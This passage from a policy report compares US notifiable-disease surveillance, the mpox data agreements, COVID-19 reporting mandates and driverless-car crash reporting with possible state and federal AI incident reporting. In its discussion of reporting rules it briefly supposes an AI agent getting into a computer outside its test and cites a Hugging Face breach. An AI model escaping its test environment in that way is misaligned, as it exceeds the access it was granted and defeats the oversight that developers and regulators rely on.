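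These errors may be tolerable in tracking a common disease, as long as they stay about the same from year to year. They would matter more for AI incidents, which are few enough that each one may need investigating. States that received a handful of reports a year would resemble the low-incidence states and would do better to copy their rules.

### Early signals and uncertain cases

Health officials accept more false alarms for a very dangerous disease. In 2021 the CSTE lowered the fever threshold in its definition of Ebola and similar infections from above 40°C to 38°C or higher. In *2022 Changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*, Jajosky (2021) told states to notify the CDC immediately of both suspected and confirmed cases of these infections.

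Nobody had to act on suspected cases of Lyme disease, and in one state in one year, more than half of the people with laboratory evidence remained suspected cases. None of them appeared in the national figures. A suspected class is useful for AI incidents only if the rules also specify who must investigate and whether to tell a federal responder in the meantime. A state could then record and pass on an event like the Hugging Face breach even if it fell below the threshold for a critical safety incident.

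Separating reporting from classification, as position statements do, would also help. A laboratory reports a positive Lyme test without having to decide whether the patient is a case. Similarly, a state could require an AI developer to report certain plain facts, such as an agent getting into a computer outside its test, and then decide for itself what kind of incident it was. The developer would have less room to justify not reporting. But the state would need people who could judge the evidence, and it would get some reports that turned out not to matter.

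### Slow votes and the emergency procedure

The annual meeting lets members correct old definitions and drop ones that no longer help. For 2026, they revised the definitions of four nationally notifiable conditions and removed the dengue-like illness category, which the CDC's system no longer accepts from states. The CSTE has changed the Lyme definition five times since national surveillance began in 1991.

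Regular revision can still be slow. According to Newby, Massachusetts changed its approach to Lyme disease in 2016, but members did not vote to ease the burden on states with many cases until 2021. The CDC published its analysis of the first year's data in February 2024, so national figures that accounted for the problem came about eight years after Massachusetts made its change.

For urgent matters, the CSTE can accept a statement three weeks before the business meeting, or up to 48 hours before it if the president considers the issue extremely urgent. Between meetings, its executive board can approve an interim statement that takes effect immediately. Under the rules in 2020, an interim statement lapsed unless members ratified it at the next business meeting.

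The board used this power for COVID-19. CDC's *NMI Notes* (2020) reports that the board approved a definition on 5 April 2020 and made the disease nationally notifiable, including infections without symptoms. This was fast for a committee, but it still came about eleven weeks after the first confirmed American case. The definition could be revised later, and in 2021 members updated it with, among other things, criteria for counting someone who caught the virus a second time.

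AI incidents would need the emergency procedure much more often. The Hugging Face breach came after the 2026 CSTE conference. On the ordinary timetable for diseases, states would vote on a definition for such an event in June 2027 and start using it in January 2028.

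## Agreements to share data: mpox in 2022 and after

Common definitions made the states' cases comparable, but they did not settle what the CDC could do with the records it received. A health department collects information about people under its own state's law and has to answer to them if someone misuses it. When the CDC asks for a new kind of data, the state therefore tends to want the terms in writing, usually in a signed data use agreement that sets out what data the state sends, what the CDC may do with it and how the CDC protects it.

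In 2022 the CDC had to get dozens of these agreements signed during an outbreak of mpox, a viral infection that causes a rash and spreads mainly through close physical contact. (American officials called it monkeypox until that November.) The agency confirmed the first US case on 18 May. Vaccination records from the states did not begin arriving until 15 August, after the outbreak had peaked.

### What one territory agreed to

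CDC's *Addendum Regarding Monkeypox to the Data Use and Sharing Agreement* (2022) brought mpox under terms that the US Virgin Islands had accepted in November 2020 for COVID-19 vaccination records. These were the main ones:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Data fields | Appendices list the fields for each federal database |
| Permitted uses | Work on the response to the outbreak, such as monitoring whether vaccines are safe and effective |
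| Onward sharing | Health agencies at every level of government, and other bodies with public health duties in the response |
| Publication | The CDC may publish findings without the territory's approval, but credits it where appropriate |
| Security | Safeguards must meet federal information security law. Where practicable, the CDC warns the territory before handing data to a court or another outside body that demands it |
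| Leaving | Either side may end the agreement with 90 days' written notice |

These terms give the CDC a lot of discretion. It can change the list of fields by issuing a new appendix, and it can publish before the territory has seen the findings. A territory that leaves the agreement can stop sending data, but federal record-keeping rules govern the data it has already sent. The territory also has a lot of discretion, because the agreement doesn't require it to send any data. If the two sides disagree, they consult each other and, if that fails, refer the matter to their managers.

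The CDC does not need patients' names for this work. The territory uploads its records to a clearinghouse run by the CDC's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and neither HHS nor the CDC can view identifiable records there without the territory's consent. A redacted copy then goes to a CDC database. Where laws restrict sharing further, software can replace each person's identifying details with a code that nobody can turn back into a name but that officials can still use to match the person's records in different databases.

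The addendum changed little beyond the name of the disease, but signing it took 18 days. The CDC signed on 25 July, the territory's health commissioner on 4 August and an assistant attorney general on 12 August. A state with an urgent AI incident to report could not wait that long, so it would need an agreement already in place.

### Three months without vaccination records

States could already voluntarily report mpox cases to the CDC, and most did. In June the agency sent them a draft agreement that would have given it broader access to their data. McPhillips reports in *Monkeypox is spreading faster than the data about it, hindering mitigation efforts* that the CDC cut the draft down to vaccination records alone after hearing the states' comments, and that only a few states had signed by late July, when the country had about 2,900 cases.

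CNN asked all 50 state health departments about sharing case data, and the 29 that replied all said they were committed to it, although some collected more than they passed on. Even so, the CDC had detailed information on only about half of the reported cases. Part of the problem was technical, and no data use agreement would have fixed it. States had to type in each case by hand or upload a file that might lose some answers. For example, if a patient gave a range for their number of sexual partners and the database accepted only an exact figure, the answer could disappear.

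On 4 August, HHS declared a public health emergency and announced that 51 jurisdictions had signed agreements on vaccination data (HHS 2022). It suggested that the declaration might give the others the justification they needed to sign. GAO's *Federal Mpox Response*, a review by Congress's audit agency, found that some jurisdictions would not sign without a federal emergency declaration, even though the CDC did not need one to collect the data.

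On 14 September 2022, CDC director Walensky told a Senate committee that the agency had a data-sharing agreement with every state but was receiving vaccination data from only 35 jurisdictions (Walensky, 2022, *Stopping the Spread of Monkeypox*). She also said the CDC had negotiated 61 agreements, so about 26 had not yet produced any data. The number of jurisdictions reporting eventually reached 57, according to the CDC's *Mpox Vaccine Administration in the U.S.*

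In the meantime, the CDC told CNN in late July that it did not have enough detailed case data to make robust forecasts. It knew how many doses the government had sent to each state but not who had received them, while there was far too little vaccine for everyone at risk. The transcript in *Murphy Discusses Data Challenges, Communication Practices to Combat Monkeypox*, from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy, shows that Walensky still did not know in mid-September how many people had gone to the hospital with mpox or which patients had been vaccinated.

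The first data on how well the vaccine protected people came out on 28 September, after federal officials had worked with jurisdictions to match vaccination records with case reports, according to the White House (2022). The agreements explain only part of that wait, because researchers cannot measure a vaccine's protection until enough people have received it and had time to catch the disease, and supplies were short in July. But until 15 August, the CDC had no state vaccination records to compare with its cases.

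Walensky told the senators that the CDC was receiving 91% of the demographic data it wanted on vaccinations, such as patients' race and ethnicity, compared with 47% for cases and 27% for tests. She credited the data use agreements. They probably helped, but the comparison overstates their effect, because the vaccination records also travelled through a system that states were already using for COVID-19.

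### What "no authority" meant

Federal law already allowed the CDC to collect and analyse data about diseases, as the Virgin Islands agreement states, but the agency had no power to make a state send them. Walensky's public statement in July that the CDC had "no authority to receive those data" was therefore imprecise.

She was more specific in her Senate testimony, where she asked Congress for authority to set a common framework for reporting. Without it, the CDC had spent months negotiating "bespoke" agreements with dozens of jurisdictions, first for COVID-19 and then for mpox. Senator Murphy, who had introduced a bill on public health data with two colleagues, agreed that the CDC should not have to negotiate the same thing repeatedly.

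"Bespoke" may exaggerate how much the agreements differed. CDC's *Jurisdiction Immunization and Vaccine Administration Data Agreement*, the template agreement for sharing COVID-19 vaccination records, has a blank for the jurisdiction's name and address. Much of the delay may have come from getting lawyers and officials in dozens of governments to approve broadly similar terms.

### One core agreement

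The CDC later tried to put agreements in place before the next emergency. On 1 December 2023 it adopted a plan for a single "core" data use agreement with each jurisdiction, which it describes as having two parts. Common provisions on confidentiality, security, data maintenance, routine uses and reporting apply to every type of core data the jurisdiction sends. Addenda set out the details for each type, such as case reports or vaccination records, and can allow for a state's own legal restrictions. If the CDC needs a new type of data, the two sides can add an addendum without changing the rest of the agreement.

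Few jurisdictions have signed. The CDC wanted 15% of them to accept the common provisions by December 2024, but its *PHDS Progress Highlights*, as it stood in May 2026, counts seven since the launch in 2024. If the CDC meant 15% of the 60 jurisdictions that send it case notifications, the target was nine, which it had still not reached well over a year after the deadline. Its *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets a modest goal of ten health departments for this year.

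The mpox agreement had a few signatures in late July 2022 and 51 by 4 August. The emergency and the agreement's narrow scope must both have helped. It covered one type of data about one disease, on terms that states had accepted before. The core agreement, by contrast, sets the general terms on which a state shares data with the CDC, and has no end date. A state AI office and a federal agency would probably get further with a short agreement about a few kinds of serious incident than with a general one about AI.

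The core agreement will not remove all the paperwork either. The CDC has a template for a separate agreement on securely exchanging information with its vaccine-ordering system, and that agreement leaves the terms of any data use agreement unchanged (CDC, 2026). The CDC is also trying to decide in advance the smallest set of data fields it needs in an emergency, and it wants at least three jurisdictions to start sending case notifications in that form in 2026. The same approach would suit AI incidents well, because in the first hours a federal responder mainly needs to know which model is involved, which systems it has reached, whether it is still active and whom to call at the company.

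### Privacy law and the removal of names

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what doctors, hospitals and insurers can disclose about their patients. An exception in its privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.512(b), lets them give identifiable information to a public health authority that the law authorises to collect it. The Virgin Islands agreement relies on this exception and identifies HHS and the CDC as public health authorities. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it.

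HIPAA would not apply to most AI incident reports, which concern a company's models and other people's computers. The people sharing those reports would worry more about revealing trade secrets, unpatched security flaws and evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

Disease records are also easier to share because they are useful without names. CSTE's *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* calls the records deidentified, but CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System Supporting Statement Section A* (2025) warns that someone could still identify a patient by combining a date of birth, a date of diagnosis and a county.

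Removing the company's name from an AI incident report would achieve much less. There are only a few frontier developers, so a description of the model and the event would often identify the company. A federal responder also has to know which company it is to ask it for help. An agreement about AI incidents would therefore have to protect information about a company that everyone handling the report could identify.

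Federal public health law offers a stronger protection, called an assurance of confidentiality. It bars the CDC from using identifiable information for any purpose other than the one it was supplied for, unless the person or institution concerned consents. An AI developer might well want similar protection. The CDC has not obtained an assurance for the notifiable disease system, which relies instead on the Privacy Act, a law that protects individuals but not companies. The CDC also undertakes not to disclose private information unless the law requires it.

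### Federal money

All 60 jurisdictions that send case notifications receive federal grants through the Epidemiology and Laboratory Capacity programme, and spend some of the money on the electronic systems that hold and transmit their case data. The CDC also funds the CSTE. This federal funding makes it much easier for states to volunteer their data.

A federal agency can require a lot of reporting as a condition of a grant. CDC's *Performance Measure Specifications and Implementation Guidance*, written for recipients of its emergency preparedness grant, estimates that the reporting takes an average of 3,168 hours per response each year, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work. These reports cover the recipient's performance rather than individual cases of disease.

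A state can in principle refuse the money, but it may not be able to afford to. Mississippi's health officer, Daniel Edney, said in an interview in Trust for America's Health's *Underfunded and Under Strain* (2026) that about 65% of his department's budget was federal, down from 80% four years earlier. He had lost $230 million in federal cuts, including money he had been using to modernise the state's data systems. He described the relationship with federal agencies as "largely unidirectional".

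Federal officials could try to make a grant depend on signing the core agreement, but that might produce signatures without much data. A case notification needs only 12 fields to be valid, so a resentful state could fill in those and leave the optional ones blank. Withdrawing the grant would be worse, because it would damage the systems that produce the data.

States can also lose federal money for reasons unrelated to reporting. In February 2026 the White House budget office ordered the CDC to take back $602 million from California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota. IPHA (2026), an Illinois public health association that condemned the order, reported that most of the cuts fell on projects to recruit and train staff and to improve data systems. California and Illinois are two of the three states with AI incident laws. If they relied on federal grants to run their AI reporting offices, they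 could lose that money in an unrelated dispute.

### Where consent runs out

The CDC's agreements with health departments did not bind hospitals or laboratories, which had not signed them, so the agency made separate voluntary arrangements with large commercial laboratories for their mpox results. It needed a statute to require reporting. But legal power did not guarantee that the government would get the data. HHS said that the August declaration allowed the federal agency that runs Medicare to collect data on mpox tests and hospital stays, yet nearly six weeks later Walensky still had no national total of patients hospitalized with mpox.

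An agreement also cannot override the law on secrecy or disclosure. The CDC promised the Virgin Islands confidentiality only as far as federal law allowed. That law includes the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. A federal agency that received AI incident reports could promise a state that it would use the act's exemptions, but only Congress could add a new one. A state office likewise could not waive confidentiality terms in its own state's law, such as those in SB 53.

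Within those limits, a state and a federal recipient could agree on which facts to share, whether the recipient may pass them to law enforcement or an intelligence agency, who may publish them, and how much warning the state gets before a court obtains them. The CDC had to negotiate with 61 governments during an outbreak. Only three states have AI incident laws so far, so a federal agency could approach all of them before the next serious incident.

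## What the CDC can and cannot require: COVID-19 reporting and its expiry

In March 2020, Congress required laboratories to report the result of every COVID-19 test to the federal government. That duty was still in force when Walensky asked the Senate for more authority over reporting in September 2022, but it ended in May 2023, when the public health emergency expired.

Mandatory COVID-19 reporting was an exception. CDC's *Public Health Data Authority* acknowledges that the agency has no general legal authority to require reports from states or healthcare organisations.

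### The powers in the Public Health Service Act

No single statute sets out the CDC's mission and programmes. Many of them rest on general provisions of the Public Health Service Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act mostly gives powers to the secretary of HHS, who can use them through the CDC. Five of them bear on disease reporting:

| Power | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
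| Collect and publish information (section 301) | The CDC can gather disease records and publish national figures | Nobody has to send the records |
| Assist states (section 311) | HHS advises states and helps them suppress disease | Emergency help follows a request from the state or local authority |
| Make grants (several sections) | The CDC can pay for state staff, laboratories and computer systems, and attach conditions | A state can refuse the money |
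| Declare an emergency (section 319) | HHS can make grants, sign contracts and support investigations, for 90 days at a time | The declaration itself creates no duty to report |
| Stop disease spreading between states (section 361) | The CDC can make rules on quarantine, inspection and similar measures | The section contains no general duty on states to send case data |

CDC cites section 301 as its authority for the national notification system. The section makes the agency a lawful recipient of case notifications.

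Most of the obligations in section 311 fall on the federal government. The U.S. Code's *Federal-State Cooperation* (2021) requires the secretary to assist states in preventing and suppressing disease and to advise them on public health. The secretary may accept their help in enforcing federal quarantine rules, but only from authorities "able and willing" to give it.

An emergency declaration under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act mostly loosens reporting rules rather than giving the federal government more access to data. The secretary can extend deadlines for people who can't submit required data because of the emergency, and can waive the penalties. For voluntary data collections, the secretary can also suspend the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the budget office approval that delayed notifications of children's COVID-19 deaths.

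Section 361 comes closest to giving the CDC the power to compel. *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* (Shen, 2021) explains that states and the federal government share regulatory authority over public health. The CDC uses the federal share, for example, to require airlines to report deaths and certain illnesses on flights. But in August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the CDC's ban on evicting tenants during the pandemic. It reasoned that the measures listed in the section, such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, showed what kind of power Congress meant to give. The case did not concern reporting, but it would make the CDC's lawyers cautious about reading a national reporting duty into the section.

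### Why Congress can't simply order the states to report

Congress could write a stronger statute, but under the Constitution's anti-commandeering rule, the federal government cannot make state governments or their officials carry out a federal programme.

The modern rule comes mainly from two Supreme Court decisions. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a provision that required states either to regulate low-level radioactive waste as Congress directed or to take ownership of it. The Court upheld other parts of the same law that offered states money for cooperating. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not conscript local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers, as a federal law had required.

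In *Printz*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can require states simply to report information. Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the majority, noted this and gave the example of a law requiring police to report missing children to the Justice Department. A federal statute requiring states to forward disease records they already held might therefore be constitutional.

A duty to create those records would be much harder to defend. If Congress ordered a state to interview patients, as Michigan's nurses did in the cyclosporiasis outbreak, it would be directing state employees to do federal work, much as it directed the police chiefs in *Printz*.

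Grants get around the rule because a state chooses whether to accept them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But in 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, if they refused to expand the programme. A modest condition on a disease surveillance grant would be much more likely to be upheld than a threat to cut off all of a health department's federal funding.

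The anti-commandeering rule protects governments, so a laboratory or an AI company can't rely on it. Congress could require frontier developers to report incidents directly to a federal agency, but it would have much more trouble ordering Cal OES to investigate those incidents on the agency's behalf.

### The COVID-19 exception

In March 2020, Congress required every laboratory that tested for COVID-19 to report each result to the HHS secretary, under section 18115 of the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act. The secretary could decide which laboratories had to report, in what form and how often, without the public comment process that federal rules normally go through.

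Even so, HHS issued its detailed instructions, *COVID-19 Pandemic Response, Laboratory Data Reporting* (2020), only on 4 June, almost ten weeks after the law passed. They told laboratories to send each result within 24 hours to the health department where the patient lived. The department would then remove identifying details and send the records to the CDC daily. Laboratories could also use a central platform that routed results to the right state and sent the CDC a version without names.

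HHS had the power to collect every result itself but chose to use the states' existing channels because health departments needed the results at once to start investigating cases. The instructions set 18 data fields for the federal government. Laboratories were also to give health departments the patient's name, street address, phone number and date of birth, which HHS did not collect.

The Act's federal mandate applied to laboratories, so this arrangement still depended on health departments to pass the results on, much as they do in ordinary notification. Congress could copy it for AI incidents by requiring developers to report to a federal agency and letting them meet that duty by reporting to a state. Developers would then have a federal duty to report even in a state with no AI law of its own.

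In September 2020 the federal government made COVID-19 reporting a condition for hospitals to take part in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. Few hospitals can afford to leave Medicare, and one that persistently refused to report could eventually lose its Medicare payments.

### What the mandates produced

The laboratory mandate gave the CDC negative results, which ordinary case reporting leaves out. A rise in cases can mean more people are ill or only that more people are getting tested. The negative results let the CDC calculate the percentage of tests that came back positive, which made it easier to tell the two apart. *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* (Silk, Scobie and colleagues, 2023) describes the laboratory data as a useful early indicator of transmission. In the busiest week of January 2022, the system covered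 about 17.4 million laboratory tests.

The data became incomplete even while the legal duty to report under section 18115 was in force. By late April 2023 the weekly number of tests had fallen below one million, partly because people were testing themselves at home, without a laboratory processing the result. Silk and colleagues also report that the data became more variable in quality over time and, in many jurisdictions, unavailable.

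The federal government kept changing its COVID-19 reporting instructions for hospitals. In July 2020 HHS told them to stop using the CDC's reporting system and report to a new one run by the department. The GAO reported in 2021 that frequent changes to the requirements were difficult for hospitals and states to follow. Hospitals returned to the CDC's system in December 2022. A federal AI agency could cause the same difficulty if it revised its reporting form after every new kind of incident.

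### What ended in May 2023

HHS had declared the emergency on 31 January 2020 and renewed it 13 times. It expired on 11 May 2023, with different results for each kind of data:

| Data | Basis for reporting | After 11 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results, including negatives | CARES Act | The federal duty ended, though state duties could continue |
| Hospital admissions | Condition of taking part in Medicare | Reporting went from daily to weekly |
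| Vaccination records | Data use agreements | The agreements ended, but most jurisdictions had signed extensions |
| Individual case notifications | Voluntary | States continued to send them |
| Weekly totals of cases and deaths | Sent by states or copied from their websites | The CDC stopped compiling them |

Congress required laboratories to report under section 18115 only until the emergency ended, so the duty expired automatically. CDC's *Lab Advisory* (2023) told laboratories that they might still have to report to their state.

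CDC (2023) warned in March that states might also receive less consistent and less complete laboratory results, especially negative ones, because many state laws covered only positive cases. The federal mandate had given state health departments results that their own laws did not require.

To estimate the share of positive tests, the CDC turned to a network of about 450 laboratories that report voluntarily. Some states had 31 laboratories in the network and others had only one, so the agency stopped publishing state-level figures and published figures for groups of states instead. The grouped figures were enough to follow a national wave of infections, but officials in a state with one participating laboratory could learn little from them about their own state.

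The hospital rule lasted longer because it rested on Medicare's own regulations. It lapsed at the end of April 2024, and reporting became voluntary. From 1 November 2024 the Medicare agency again required weekly reports, this time on COVID-19, influenza and RSV, another common respiratory virus. The federal government could restore the hospital duty by regulation, but restoring the laboratory duty would have required a new Act of Congress.

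The CDC also dropped the weekly totals, which it had obtained without a mandate, so the expiry isn't a clean comparison of compulsory and voluntary reporting. Silk and colleagues explain that those totals had become less representative as people tested less or tested at home. The expiry does show the danger of tying a reporting duty to a declared emergency. AI incidents also happen between emergencies, and a duty written for one emergency would lapse before the next.

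### Should the CDC have a permanent power?

The CDC wanted Congress to give it standing authority over data. Its *Public Health Data Authority* argues that outbreaks spread past the state borders that limit a health department's power. It says national standards would let neighbouring states learn of a threat before it reached them, and would leave hospitals and laboratories with fewer conflicting forms to fill in. The CDC leaflet *Data Authority Improves Public Health* adds that states would negotiate fewer data use agreements and could see each other's data more easily. Digital Health Insights' *CDC, HHS lack data collection authority* (2023) accepts that the rollback of May 2023 looked minimal, but argues that the lack of authority limited the government's ability to deal with new threats.

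Congress has considered bills on public health data, including Senator Murphy's, but has not given the CDC a general power to require reporting. In late 2022 it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which wrote the CDC director's position and responsibilities into statute but left notification voluntary.

The mpox outbreak is the best evidence for the CDC's case for more authority, because a statute could have settled in advance what took months to negotiate. The cyclosporiasis response was short of interviewers, and a federal order would not have supplied them. Authority helps most when the data exist and the obstacle is permission to share them.

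The leaflet describes what the CDC would ask for as "minimal necessary data elements", but these might include laboratory reports, death records, emergency department visits, hospital beds and wastewater. States could reasonably worry that a power to require all of this would expand. The promised reduction in paperwork also depends on states giving up their own forms, because otherwise laboratories would have to fill in a federal form as well as the state ones.

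The other main argument against a permanent power is that every future administration would have it, including ones that states do not trust to use the data fairly. This concern was fairly abstract in 2022 but became much more concrete in 2026.

### Distrust in 2025 and 2026

The CDC has lost a large part of its staff. The agency had an estimated 12,705 civil servants in March 2025, according to a union-backed analysis reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. By May 2026, 3,539 had left and another 271 were on paid leave and not allowed to work. In October 2026, ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* reported that the agency was slow to replace them.

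CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts* reports that 99% of the CDC workers in one survey thought federal cuts and a lack of leadership had left the agency unprepared for a health emergency. People who have just watched their colleagues lose their jobs are not neutral judges of its readiness, but they do know what the agency can no longer do.

In April 2025 the CDC also proposed to revise or delete 26 of the questions states answer in the notification system, 11 of them about mpox, to comply with an executive order on how agencies treat sex and gender. The CDC and the states normally choose the questions together, but this change came from the White House.

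States began to organise among themselves. AABB's *Northeast States Announce Public Health Collaborative* (2025) lists ten states and New York City as members of a group made public in September 2025, with working groups on data collection, epidemiology and laboratories. California, Oregon and Washington announced a similar alliance the same month. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, a northeastern member, said its group had shared information on emergency preparations for football World Cup matches and was coordinating the work of state laboratories.

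Much of this was meant to replace what the CDC no longer provided. The American Public Health Association reported that the northeastern group was particularly concerned about outbreak response without the CDC cooperative agreements that help states with surveillance. A cooperative agreement is a grant under which CDC staff take a substantial part in the work (Congressional Research Service, 2022), so a state that loses one can lose expert help as well as money. Slides from the Northeast Public Health Collaborative list shared data systems and laboratories among its longer-term plans for replacing lost capacity, and describe such projects as harder and more expensive.

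A regional group can't easily do the CDC's job of combining cases from across the country. The northeastern members are home to more than a fifth of the US population, but Michigan, which detected the lettuce outbreak that reached 21 states, was in neither alliance when they launched.

The sharpest dispute was over two deaths that Pennsylvania attributed to measles in August 2026. The HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., publicly questioned them, and the CDC removed them from its website. NPR's *As diseases loom, CDC's response to measles deaths stirs fears* (2026) calls Kennedy's intervention unprecedented, because a state normally determines the cause of death and the CDC usually defers to it. Kennedy suggested that a member of the governor's staff might have fabricated the deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Prominent public health association tells CDC to count all measles-related deaths*.

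Anne Zink, Alaska's former chief medical officer, told NPR that she saw "a breakdown in the coordination and trust" between states and the federal government. Demetre Daskalakis, who had resigned from the CDC to protest political interference, called the agency's handling of the deaths dangerous.

The disagreement grew with the outbreak. News From The States' *As Pennsylvania's measles-associated death toll rises, the CDC's count lags. Why?* (2026) reported eight deaths and nearly 1,600 cases in Pennsylvania as of mid-November. CIDRAP reports that by early December, states had recorded 17 measles deaths in 2026, nine of them in Pennsylvania, while the CDC listed 12 without making clear which ones.

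### Did states stop notifying?

The available evidence suggests that states did not stop reporting other diseases to the CDC after the COVID-19 requirement expired. Hallas (2026), in *CDC reveals measles rates hit 35-year high after recent outbreaks*, reports that the CDC had counted 2,318 measles cases by late July, more than in all of 2025. That summer, 47 states also reported cyclosporiasis cases to the agency.

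The national figures still seem to include Pennsylvania, even after the dispute. Other states accounted for only eight of the 17 measles deaths, so if the CDC's 12 all come from those 17, at least four must be from Pennsylvania.

This evidence doesn't measure how complete or prompt notification was. States may have sent records later than before, or left more fields blank, without any visible change in the national totals. States also have the most to gain from taking part when they face measles or a huge outbreak of food poisoning. Distrust might do more damage to the reporting of less urgent diseases, where a state gets little in return.

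The states answered the dispute over deaths through the CSTE, whose members approved a standard definition on 7 December 2026 without a dissenting vote. For months, the CDC had said in a footnote to its count that it was working with the council on one. A death can meet the definition's first test if the person had tested positive for measles, or had symptoms and had been in contact with someone infected. ABC News' *What should count as a measles-associated death?* (2026) adds that the council wanted state health officials to make the decision.

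The vote can't compel the CDC to publish the states' number. The CDC defers to the states' findings only by custom, which a health secretary can override. A state that sends AI incident reports to the federal government would face the same risk, particularly if the administration wanted to play down an incident at a favoured company. The state could protect itself by publishing its own count and by asking the federal recipient to record the state's classification alongside its own whenever the two differ.

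### What federal authority contributes

The voluntary system works without a federal command, but it relies on the federal government for four things. A federal body that took AI incident reports from states would need some equivalent of each:

- A lawful recipient. Section 301 gives the CDC this role.
- Money. Besides the regular grants to states, HHS can draw on a Public Health Emergency Fund, provided Congress has put money into it.
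- Protection of the data. Federal privacy and security laws cover patients' records, but AI companies would need different protections.
- The capacity to respond. HHS can send a state temporary help for up to six months if the state asks. In a declared emergency it can also hire up to 500 people a year without the usual procedures, under a power that expires in September 2028. But a state that asks for an experienced investigator needs the CDC to have one available.

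## Driverless-car crashes reported to a state and to a federal agency

Companies that test or run driverless cars in California already have to report one kind of AI incident, crashes, to both the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA gets its reports directly from the companies, whereas the CDC relies on health departments to pass on their cases.

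### What California collects

For years, California set a low threshold for reporting driverless-car crashes. *Reporting Collisions*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required a company to report within 10 days any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone, if its car was operating on a public road under a testing permit. Companies also had to report each year how many miles their cars had driven autonomously.

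On 28 April 2026, California aligned its collision reports with the federal ones. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) extends the collision reports to cars in public service and requires information that the federal agency doesn't routinely collect, such as braking events, cars that get stuck, and mileage every month or quarter. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review.

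California copied its crash definition from a federal agency, which is much quicker than the joint vote states use to set disease definitions. But the new definition probably excludes some minor crashes that the old rule covered, such as when another driver lightly bumps a stationary driverless car. California's totals from before and after April 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, as with Lyme disease counts from before and after 2022.

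### The federal order

Congress lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". The agency first issued such an order for automated driving in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and partial driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person stays fully attentive. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

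| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Partial driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a crash that hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except tow-aways |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report required |

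The five days begin when the company hears of an alleged crash, even if it hasn't checked the allegation. A crash is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. NHTSA kept this definition in 2026 partly because companies have to make few judgement calls about what to report. Position statements on diseases likewise leave the judgement to the health department.

The order binds only the companies NHTSA has named in it and served with a copy. There were 106 of them in 2026. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. It can claim confidentiality for only three parts of a report: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes most of the rest. The agency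 says federal law prevents it from giving the confidential parts to state governments, so a state that wants them has to get them from the company.

Compulsory reports still contain errors. NHTSA found that some companies had classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and is working with them to correct the records.

### What changed in 2025, and where the order stands

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often did not start its follow-up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

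A five-day reporting deadline does little harm in most cases, because a crash is over by the time anyone reports it, while some AI incidents are still going on. But even for AI incidents, a deadline of a few hours would achieve little if the federal agency receiving the report had nobody ready to act on it.

NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of the most minor crashes and duplicate reports of a crash from a second company. The duplicates had sometimes confused its staff. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. This saves paperwork but makes it harder to tell a company with no crashes from one that failed to report them. A state that supervises only a few frontier developers could keep the monthly confirmation with little extra work.

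In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the agency would keep the order unchanged and ask the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection. The agency expected 9,574 submissions a year, each taking about two hours. The order requires reporting until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, but the agency plans to write the requirement into regulations.

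Some commenters wanted the order to cover near misses as well. NHTSA refused because this would give companies more work. It also declined to adapt the order to overlapping state requirements because it wants consistent federal rules to replace differing state ones.

### Investigations and recalls

At the federal level, NHTSA both receives crash reports and responds to them. Even if no state forwards a report, NHTSA can ask a company for more information about a crash and open a defect investigation, and companies are legally required to recall vehicles with safety defects.

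In late 2026, incidents with cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, involved both the state and federal governments. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. The California DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide.

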